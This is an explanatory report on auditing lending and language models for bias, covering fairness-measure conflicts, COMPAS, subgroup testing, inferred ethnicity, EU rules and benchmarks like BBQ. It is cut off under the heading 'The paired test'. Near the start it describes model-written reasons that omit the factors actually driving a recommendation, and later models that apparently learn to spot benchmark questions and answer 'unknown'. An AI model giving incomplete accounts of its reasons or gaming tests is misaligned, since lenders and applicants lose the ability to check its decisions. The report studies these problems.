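Suppose the model recommends a refusal and cites two missed payments and a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. The lender can check both facts against the file and decide whether its policy treats them as grounds for refusal. If the facts are correct and the policy does, the lender may be able to justify the refusal whatever produced the recommendation. If the applicant never missed a payment, staff should disregard the recommendation and assess the file again.

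The lender should not rely on the text alone to tell the applicant that these facts caused the model's recommendation, or that they were the only causes. It also cannot assure the applicant that a lower debt ratio would have changed the result until it has rerun the model with that ratio, several times if the output varies.

A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence of bias than of its absence. If the reasoning treats a loan applicant's foreign-sounding name as a warning sign, the lender has good grounds to investigate, even though the name may not have changed the outcome. Reasoning that never mentions the name is very weak evidence that the name had no effect, because it could still be an unverbalised bias, a factor that changes the model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning.

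In the branch manager example, the lender could see the note's effect by removing it and running the 82 files again, because most of the recommendations should change back to approval. But someone at the lender would first have to suspect the note, and nothing in the model's stated reasons would lead them to.

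## Why measures of fairness conflict

Neither attributions nor written reasons can show that a model is free of bias, so the lender also has to compare the model's results for different groups of applicants. It first has to choose a fairness measure. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of proposed measures at 109, and a model that passes one often has to fail another.

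### The main measures

The lender refuses applicants whom its model flags as likely defaulters. It normally doesn't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid, but suppose for now that it does. Every applicant is then a flagged defaulter (true positive, TP), a flagged payer (false positive, FP), an approved payer (true negative, TN) or an approved defaulter (false negative, FN).

| Measure | What has to match between groups | Formula |
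|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all applicants whom the lender refuses | (TP + FP) / everyone |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of payers whom the lender refuses | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Equal false negative rates | Share of defaulters whom the lender approves | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equal precision | Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Calibration | Share of defaulters among people with the same risk score | P(default, given score s) = s |

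Researchers also call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity. Equalised odds means both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

Another approach compares individuals instead of groups and requires that similar people receive similar scores. The difference between two applicants' scores must be no more than a constant times a measure of how much the applicants differ. Somebody has to define that measure, and so decide whether two people with the same income and different postcodes count as alike. Luo and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted way to measure similarity, which makes this approach less common in high-stakes uses.

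### How the conflict arises

The base rate, p, is the share of a group who default. The true positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these two quantities and precision fix the false positive rate. For a group of N people:

1. There are p × N defaulters, so the number of true positives is p × N × true positive rate.
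2. Each true positive comes with (1 − precision) / precision false positives on average. At a precision of 60%, for example, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of payers, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, and its model has the same precision and true positive rate for both.

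| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Defaulters refused (true positive rate) | 120 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| All applicants refused | 200 | 400 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Payers refused | 80 of 800 | 160 of 600 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 26.7% |

A reliable payer in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The lender could lower group B's false positive rate to 10% at the same precision, but it would then catch only 22.5% of that group's defaulters, creating a gap between the groups in the share of defaulters caught. To lower the rate to 10% and still catch 60% of group B's defaulters, the lender would have to raise its precision for that group to 80%, creating a gap in precision instead.

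Refusal rates also differ, at 20% and 40%. A group's refusal rate is p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate, where p is the group's default rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different default rates, their refusal rates can match only when the true and false positive rates are equal. The model then refuses defaulters and payers equally often, as a lottery would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that only random selection gives both equal refusal rates and equal error rates.

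### The theorem for risk scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores, before anyone sets a threshold. It considers three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for defaulters in both groups, and the same average score for payers in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

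The lender's figures show why. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score of defaulters a and that of payers b. Then:

Group A: 0.20 = 0.20a + 0.80b

Group B: 0.40 = 0.40a + 0.60b

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so every defaulter scores 100% and every payer 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and imperfect scores could also satisfy them. The argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to scores assigned by loan officers.

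*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that researchers on educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s. It also proves that the lender cannot avoid the conflict by transforming its data. If base rates differ and the transformed data carry no information about group membership, either overall or among people with the same outcome, then the data also carry no information about default.

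### The COMPAS dispute

The modern debate began in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
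|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), pointed to the tool's similar precision for Black and white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company accused the journalists of choosing statistics that ignored the difference in base rates. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a US probation journal, also rejected ProPublica's finding. Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were approximately calibrated. Northpointe also objected to including medium scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap widened, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

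Both sides' figures were right, and Chouldechova's identity links them. Different base rates account for much of the disparity in false positive rates, but not all of it. The odds of a new arrest, p / (1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so with equal precision and equal true positive rates, their false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high. The actual ratio was 1.91, mainly because the tool also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%) than of white ones (52%).

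ProPublica later quoted the view that a score might be unbiased for the sentencer but biased for the defendant. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly matches fairness measures to uses. It favours equal false positive rates for detention decisions, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. It favours equal false negative rates for screening tests that only trigger a second look, and calibration for clinical scores that physicians read.

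### How close a model can come

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed precision and both error rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. They found that many combinations of these measures were then possible if base rates were less than 20 points apart. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjusted models' outputs so that selection rates, error rates and precision were all nearly equal between groups, with little loss of performance.

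The lender could meet the 5-point standard by refusing fewer people. Suppose precision is 60% in group A and 65% in group B, and the true positive rates are 35% and 30%. The identity gives false positive rates of 5.8% and 10.8%. But the lender would approve 410 of the 600 defaulters instead of 240. A more accurate model would be a better solution. If precision were 75% in group A and 80% in group B, with true positive rates of 60% and 55%, the false positive rates would be 5.0% and 9.2%.

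Bell and colleagues also looked for suitable selections of people in real datasets. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, a suitable selection existed whatever share of people the lender flagged. None existed for a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. None existed for an exam in Ukrainian either, where the base rates were 4% and 11%, so a small gap in base rates does not guarantee a suitable selection. The researchers searched with the outcomes already known, so their results do not show that a model could find a fair selection from the information available beforehand.

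Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction. Bell's results are compatible with this because 5 points is a large difference to permit. Whether it is too large depends on the use. In group B, a difference of 5 points in the false positive rate corresponds to 30 reliable payers.

### Whether every measure concerns fairness

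Some philosophers argue that the conflict matters less than it seems, because several of the measures are not requirements of fairness. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) describes a thought experiment in which people each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the chance on each label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

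Room A has 12 people whose coins are labelled with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 whose coins are labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. In each room, 10 of the 20 coins land heads, as the labels imply. If heads is predicted for every coin labelled above 0.5, the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and precision is 75% and 60%. Nobody is treated unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that equality on these measures cannot be necessary for fairness. Calibration is the only measure that the example does not rule out as a requirement.

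The same thing happens in lending. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 20%. If group B has more applicants at 25%, three quarters of whom would repay, it will have more false positives under the same standard. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group as well as on how the lender treats people near the threshold, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) calls the problem of infra-marginality. To equalise error rates, the lender might have to approve someone in group B at 25% and refuse someone in group A at 18%. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) likewise argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fair procedure.

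This is a good argument against treating every gap in error rates as proof of unfairness, but a weaker one for ignoring such gaps. Hedden accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness, and that real groups differ from the rooms in the example, since race and sex affect people's circumstances and have been grounds for oppression. According to a reply to Hedden, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary, the coin example does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and the measures Hedden rejects may even be necessary for some of them.

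Calibration is not sufficient either. The lender could ignore income and score every applicant by the average default rate in their postcode. If those averages held for both groups, the scores would be calibrated, but the lender would still refuse reliable payers in poor districts. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) adds that everyone belongs to many groups, so calibration by race does not guarantee that a score means the same for everybody. For example, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with that rating. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that calibration and equal error rates may each be required in some contexts and not in others, which seems the most defensible position.

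### Doubts about the base rates

The theorems take recorded outcomes as given, but the records may be wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that COMPAS data record who was arrested, not who committed crimes. Using causal methods, they find racial bias in the data and conclude that models like COMPAS make it worse. They argue that fairness constraints can correct this bias, so a model can become less accurate at predicting arrests without becoming less accurate at predicting crime.

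If the true rates of offending were equal across groups, the measures would not conflict when applied to actual offending. But Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also say that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes. Their argument therefore gives reason to doubt the recorded difference in rates without showing that the true rates are equal.

Adjusting the data until the base rates match is a risky remedy because it can leave a disparity that the usual measures miss. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which Sariola and others did this with hiring data. The usual measures then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study.

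Base rates can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. If lower pay causes more women to default, better records will not close the gap in default rates. Hedden suggests that the best response may then be to change something outside the model, such as tax policy or how an organisation acts on the scores.

### Who chooses the measure

Whether a test finds bias depends on the measure used. The lender's model has no gap in precision or true positive rate, but it has gaps of 16.7 points in false positive rates and 20 points in refusal rates. A supplier's claim that the model is "free of bias" is informative only if the supplier names the measure and defends the choice.

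Testing more measures gives a fuller picture, but someone still has to choose among them. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of measures can certify a model as fair if the groups' data differ in any way, even when base rates are equal. But their definition of a violated criterion is very broad and includes differences that few people would call unfair, such as one group having longer commutes. Combining measures into one score doesn't remove the choice either, because someone has to set the weights. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) shows that the overall verdict on COMPAS changes with the weights.

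*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* notes that even comparing two groups' rates involves a choice between using the difference and using the ratio. Refusal rates of 1% and 2% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 40% and 41%, but in the first case one group's rate is double the other's.

Technical staff usually choose which fairness measure to use. Luo and colleagues report that AI experts tend to favour popular measures that are easy to apply, or reuse whatever their organisation used before. Smith, Burke and Fiesler interviewed 21 specialists for *Pragmatic Fairness* (2025) and found that business constraints also shape how companies evaluate fairness.

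Amsterdam chose openly between measures of fairness when it built its model to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
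| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data, which largely closed the gap on that measure but widened the gap on the last one. The theorems prove that the gaps cannot all be zero. They do not prove that narrowing one always widens another, so Lighthouse Reports overstates them when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

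The people a model judges seldom help choose the fairness measure, and they may choose differently from experts. Luo and colleagues asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit-rating model. Most used different measures for different attributes. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which tests whether the result would stay the same if only that attribute changed. None chose equal selection rates, one of the measures experts use most. They also tended to tolerate smaller gaps, on average 3% to 6% for the most common pairings of attribute and measure, whereas experts often accept 10% or 20%. Each average comes from only a handful of people, and nine participants said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand.

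Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that better measures can settle such questions. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) treats fairness measures as diagnostics that may reveal a discriminatory system, not as constraints to satisfy. He thinks how strong any correction should be is a political question. He also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity at all. Courts would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not committed, and comparing groups cannot settle whether that is acceptable.

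## What statistical tests for bias can miss

Even after the lender has chosen a fairness measure, comparing refusal rates between groups can miss bias. The affected group may be too small to test or may not appear in the lender's records, and the records may be wrong. A correct result can also stop being true when the applicants change.

### Too few people in each subgroup

A subgroup is a group defined by a combination of attributes, such as women over 60. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full combinations, so the lender's 10,000 applicants leave fewer than ten people in each on average. The number of people that a test needs in each of two groups is approximately:

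n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. A z₁ of 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. A z₂ of 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. Distinguishing refusal rates of 10% and 15% then requires about 680 people per group.

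That figure is for a single comparison planned in advance. If the lender ran 1,024 tests at the 5% level on an unbiased model, it would get about 51 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises z₁ to 4.06 and the requirement to about 2,090 people per group. The lender would need 214 years of applications to reach that number in an average combination. Comparing each combination with all other applicants lowers the requirement to about 1,000 people, which is still about 100 times the number of applicants an average combination has in a year.

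With only ten people in a combination, the lender could detect only extreme treatment. If the usual refusal rate is 10%, the lender would expect one refusal among the ten, and the corrected test would not flag a problem until seven were refused.

The lender can test broader subgroups defined by two attributes, such as "female and over 60". Ten attributes give 180 of these subgroups, with 2,500 people in each if every attribute divides the applicants evenly, but real attributes rarely do. If 5% of applicants belong to an ethnic minority and 10% have a disability, only about 50 people will be in both groups.

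This limit comes from the amount of data, so larger organisations can overcome it. A credit agency with 20 million records would have an average of nearly 20,000 people in each combination.

### Fair to each group but not to combinations

Testing each attribute separately can miss even extreme bias. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population divided evenly by sex and race, and a model that selects every Black man and every white woman but rejects every Black woman and every white man. The model selects half of each sex and half of each race, so separate tests by sex and by race find no difference.

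In the American case *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated against Black women. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, partly because the judge was concerned that protected classes would multiply (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024, *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*).

Kearns and colleagues also found the problem in real data. They used records of 1,994 American communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime, and treated 18 inputs, mostly about race, as protected attributes. They used an existing method to train a model with approximately equal false positive rates across 36 groups, each defined by one attribute. They then searched the groups defined by weighted sums of the attributes and found one whose false positive rate was substantially different. *Fairness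 of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2019 follow-up in which several common methods for making models fairer often had the same weakness.

In the crime data, reducing such gaps made the models less accurate. The models that Kearns and colleagues trained to be fair to subgroups ranged from 12% error with some remaining unfairness to 21% error with none that the researchers could find. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

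No model can be fair to every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of subgroup to test.

### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

The lender could search for the subgroup that its model treats worst instead of testing every subgroup. Any rule based only on protected attributes, such as "female and over 60", defines a subgroup. If the rule predicts the model's refusals better than guessing, the people who fit it have an unusual refusal rate. Finding the worst-treated subgroup therefore means finding the rule that best predicts refusals.

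Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a mistreated subgroup is as hard as agnostic learning, a problem that no known method solves in a reasonable time for every dataset, even when the rules to be learned are simple. Hsu, Huang and Juba proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the search can remain hard when the attributes follow a normal distribution, and even when the auditor only has to say whether a mistreated subgroup exists. Their proof concerns subgroups whose members have a weighted sum of attributes above some threshold. They found an efficient method for the special case in which the threshold divides the population in half.

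These results matter less to the lender than its shortage of data does. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 59,048 subgroups, since a rule can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, and an ordinary computer can check them all in seconds. But the number grows quickly with more attributes. In *humancompatible.detect* (2025), Matilla, Němeček and colleagues put it at up to 5,772,124,799 for US census data.

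*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that makes such searches more practical. The measure is the largest difference, across all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of all refused applicants and its share of all approved applicants. Optimisation software can find the subgroup with the largest difference without checking each one in turn. On census datasets with up to 14 attributes and 380,000 people, the software almost always finished within ten minutes.

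The amount of data needed also grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of subgroups. With k yes-or-no attributes, the true value exceeds the measured one by at most the following margin, with probability 1 − 2δ:

4 × √[(2k + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of refused applicants or the number of approved applicants, whichever is smaller. For a lender with ten attributes and 1,000 refusals, the margin at 95% confidence is 44 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. Lowering it to 5 points would take about 78,000 refusals. This guarantee covers the worst case, and much smaller samples gave good estimates in the paper's experiments.

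The measure needs less data partly because it gives small subgroups little weight. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 of its 10,000 applicants, and two subgroups have these results:

| | Smaller subgroup | Larger subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 2,000 |
| Refusal rate | 50% | 12% |
| Share of all refused applicants | 2.0% | 24.0% |
| Share of all approved applicants | 0.2% | 19.6% |
| Difference | 1.8 points | 4.4 points |

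The search would rank the larger subgroup as worse treated, although its refusal rate is only 2 points above the average. An ordinary test would easily detect the treatment of the 40 people, even after correction for 1,024 tests. Kearns and colleagues also weight each gap by subgroup size, because rates in small subgroups are hard to estimate. The lender should therefore search for the worst-treated subgroup and also run ordinary tests on small groups it has reason to worry about.

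Checking a random sample also saves time. Martinez Matilla and Marecek (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Bias Detection with Subsampled Point-to-Subspace Distances*, test whether the results for one subgroup stay within a set tolerance of those for the whole population. They divide the results into cells, such as each combination of risk score and age band, and check a random sample of the cells. Any cell the test finds outside the tolerance really is outside it in the data, but the test can miss such cells. The chance that it misses all of them is known and small only when a large enough share of the cells are outside the tolerance.

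A search that finds a mistreated subgroup is easier to trust than one that finds none, because anyone can check a reported subgroup by counting its refusals. The claim that no worse subgroup exists depends on the software. Hsu, Huang and Juba warn that an optimiser's failure to find a mistreated subgroup is not proof of fairness, because rounding errors and shortcuts can make it miss one.

The lender's software may not be able to search for groups the user has not thought of. Matilla and colleagues compared their own toolkit with five others and found that two, including the widely used Fairlearn, can measure bias only against groups the user names.

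### Inferring attributes from names and addresses

A lender cannot compare ethnic groups if it has never recorded ethnicity. It also cannot rely on attribution scores to find proxies for ethnicity, because those scores can change when it retrains the model. It could ask applicants to state their ethnicity, but those who answer may differ from those who do not. Many organisations therefore estimate ethnicity from names and addresses.

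A common method combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B. The applicant's district is home to 1 in 1,000 members of group B and 4 in 1,000 of everyone else. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then:

(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4) = 27%

Based on the surname alone, the applicant probably belonged to group B, but adding the address made it more likely that they did not. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname and address are unrelated.

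Mistakes in these estimates distort the measured gap. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants belong to group B, and the lender refuses 15% of them and 10% of the others. It correctly identifies 1,600 members of group B, misses 400 and wrongly includes 400 other applicants. If the mistakes are unrelated to refusals, the measured refusal rates are 14% and 10.25%. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.75, and detecting it takes about 1.8 times as many applicants.

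The mistakes are probably related to refusals, because an address can affect both the estimate of ethnicity and the lending decision. Suppose the 400 missed members of group B live in wealthier districts and have a refusal rate of only 5%, while the other 1,600 have a rate of 17.5%. The overall rate for group B is still 15%, but the measured gap is now 6.25 points. The lender can't tell whether its figure is too low or too high without knowing the true ethnicity of at least some applicants. Names and addresses also reveal little about other attributes, such as disability or sexual orientation.

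### The EU rule on sensitive data

European law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. An estimate of someone's ethnicity probably counts too, so organisations are unlikely to avoid the restriction by inferring ethnicity instead of asking for it.

The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). In 2026, the European Union extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

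The processing must be "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to keep that standard, as the National Law Review reported. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
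- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

A lender that developed its own model is a provider and will have to look for bias once the high-risk rules start to apply. A lender that bought its model is allowed to use sensitive data to test it, but the new exception expressly does not require it to. Such a lender has little incentive to test, because testing brings legal work and may reveal a problem it then has to fix.

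The rule allows a well-planned test of ethnic bias but makes routine testing harder. The duty to delete the data may mean collecting it again for the next test, and the ban on access by others could complicate work with an outside auditor.

### Records that hide the bias

Some tests compare a model's predictions with records of what later happened. If those records are biased, the tests can miss the same bias in the model.

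The best-known example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was meant to identify patients with complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of care. Black patients have less access to care, so their care costs less than that of white patients with the same needs. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more.

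The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients (4.8 against 3.8). The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A test that used cost as the outcome would have shown little bias, because Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had diagnoses, laboratory results and other medical records. They note that outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm this closely.

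The lender's records of default could have a similar fault. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups miss payments, but staff give some borrowers in group A extra time and record only 7% of that group as defaulting. A model that learns from these records will give group B higher risk scores. The scores will look accurate for both groups if the lender checks them against the same records. To find the bias, the lender needs a second source, such as bank statements showing when each payment arrived.

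### Outcomes that nobody observes

The earlier example of groups A and B assumed that the lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid. In practice it rarely does, so it can't calculate a false positive rate or precision. It would know that it refused 200 people in group A and 400 in group B, but it would see only that 720 approved applicants in group A and 440 in group B repaid.

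If every refused applicant would have defaulted, both false positive rates would be zero. If all of them would have repaid, the rates would be 200/920 = 22% for group A and 400/840 = 48% for group B. The true rates in that example were 10% and 26.7%, but the lender's records are also consistent with equal rates, or with a higher rate for group A.

The lender can narrow these ranges in three ways, all imperfect. It could find out how refused applicants fared with other lenders, but many will not have got a loan anywhere, and those who did may have had different terms. It could estimate their outcomes from similar applicants it approved, but this assumes that its records include everything that matters. The most reliable way is to approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. If it approved 1 in 20 of its 1,000 refusals a year, it would learn 50 outcomes,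 too few to compare groups usefully, and would lose money on those who defaulted.

### Changes after the test

A test result describes how a model behaved when used on particular people during a particular period. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that a measured disparity depends on the data distribution as well as the model.

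Suppose the lender's model refuses 30% of applicants with short job histories and 5% of everyone else. If 20% of applicants in each group have short job histories, the model refuses 10% of each group. Then a factory closes in an area where many members of group B live, and the share of group B's applicants with short job histories rises to 45%. Group B's refusal rate rises to 16.25%, although nobody has changed the model.

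A model can also have a fault that barely changes the test result because it affects few applicants. For example, the model might treat self-employed people over 60 badly, but only a handful of them apply each year. If an advertising campaign brings in 500 more, the fault will affect far more people.

The lender can also cause changes by retraining the model or moving the threshold for refusal. Refusal rates that are equal at a threshold of 20% may not be equal at 15%. Results from a supplier's test on borrowers in another country may not hold for the lender's own applicants.

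Regular retesting helps, but a test that uses data on defaults can't be run until the loans have been outstanding for some time, so its results always describe past applicants. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. Even if the model is unbiased, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one.

### What a null result supports

A test that finds no statistically significant difference does not show that there is no difference. A lender can learn more from a confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose it refuses 10.4% of 5,000 women and 10.0% of 5,000 men. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.8 to 1.6 percentage points, so the lender has good evidence that any gap in refusal rates is small. If it refuses 11 of 100 applicants in a small minority and 10% of everyone else, the interval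 runs from about −5 to 7 points. Neither gap is statistically significant, but in the second case the minority could still be at a serious disadvantage.

The lender should therefore decide before testing how large a gap it would tolerate. It can report that a gap is within that tolerance only if the whole interval falls within it. With a tolerance of 2 points, the comparison of women and men passes, and the comparison for the minority is inconclusive.

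An accurate statement would name the measure, the groups, the period and the interval. The lender could say that, among the 10,000 people who applied in 2026, the difference in refusal rates between women and men was probably no more than 1.6 percentage points. It should add that it did not test for ethnic bias, could not assess most combinations of attributes, and does not know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. The statement would cover only approvals and refusals, since a model that writes free text needs other tests.

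A supplier's claim to have found "no significant bias" means very little without the number of people tested. With 50 people in each group, a test would miss a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 15% almost nine times out of ten.

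## Testing language models for bias

The lender's model for predicting default always produces a probability, so the lender can count refusals and compare groups. A language model that reads applicants' letters produces free text, such as a summary, a recommendation or a draft reply, so a tester has to decide what to measure. Staff can also give the model a new task at any time, so no test covers every use. Its answers can change with the wording of the request and with surrounding text unrelated to the applicant.

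A bias test can reach different conclusions depending on which of a model's outputs it measures. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five language models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that suggested different sexes and ethnic groups but had the same work history, education and skills. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher on average for the male versions. It also described the female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for agency. Across the five models, the recommended jobs differed only slightly between men and women, so an auditor who checked only those recommendations would have found much less bias.

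### Question benchmarks

The most common test is a fixed set of questions. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, as the standard set for language models. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), BBQ has 58,492 questions on nine attributes, such as age and religion, and two combinations of attributes.

A question in this style might say that a man and a woman both applied for a loan, and then ask which of them was bad with money. The possible answers are the man, the woman and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the text gives no evidence and the correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds a sentence that settles the question. *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the formulas for the scores:

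r = stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown"

Score with evidence = 100 × (2r − 1)

Score without evidence = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 80 and the opposite answer to 20. Then r is 0.8, and the score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 6. A score of zero means that the model made no errors, or that its errors were split evenly between stereotyped and opposite answers.

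Some models score close to zero on BBQ. *HALF* (2025) reports 0.0 for Claude 4 on ambiguous questions about gender identity and about race. Yet in the hiring tests described below, Claude Sonnet 4 made different decisions about candidates who differed only in sex or race. Keita and colleagues cite a study by Sorokovikova and others in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in advice on salary negotiations. A good BBQ score therefore does not show that a model treats applicants alike. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can learn to recognise such questions and answer "unknown", which is not an option in a loan decision. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that BBQ's questions come from templates, reflect American culture and may not capture the variety of natural language.

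The scores also depend on how the tester formats the questions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models on BBQ questions in 22 formats. The formats differed in how the answer options looked, such as whether they had letters, numbers or bullets, and in whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. For a typical model and category, the format accounted for 55–61% of the variation in scores, compared with about 19% expected by chance. One model's score for age bias on ambiguous questions was 0.04 in one format and 0.20 in another, on a scale from −1 to 1. Some scores changed sign, though in the published examples one of the two values was always close to zero. The models' rankings also changed, so a supplier could pick a format in which its model looks better than a competitor's.

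Tang and colleagues propose observing conversations instead. Two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question, and the researchers give one copy an identity, such as a Black physician. They then count how often each copy abandons its answer for the other's, and check whether this depends on the identity. In 8 million conversations, each model had its own pattern, which recurred across benchmarks. That makes the measurement more stable, but a lender would still not learn from it how the model treats loan applicants.

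### The paired test

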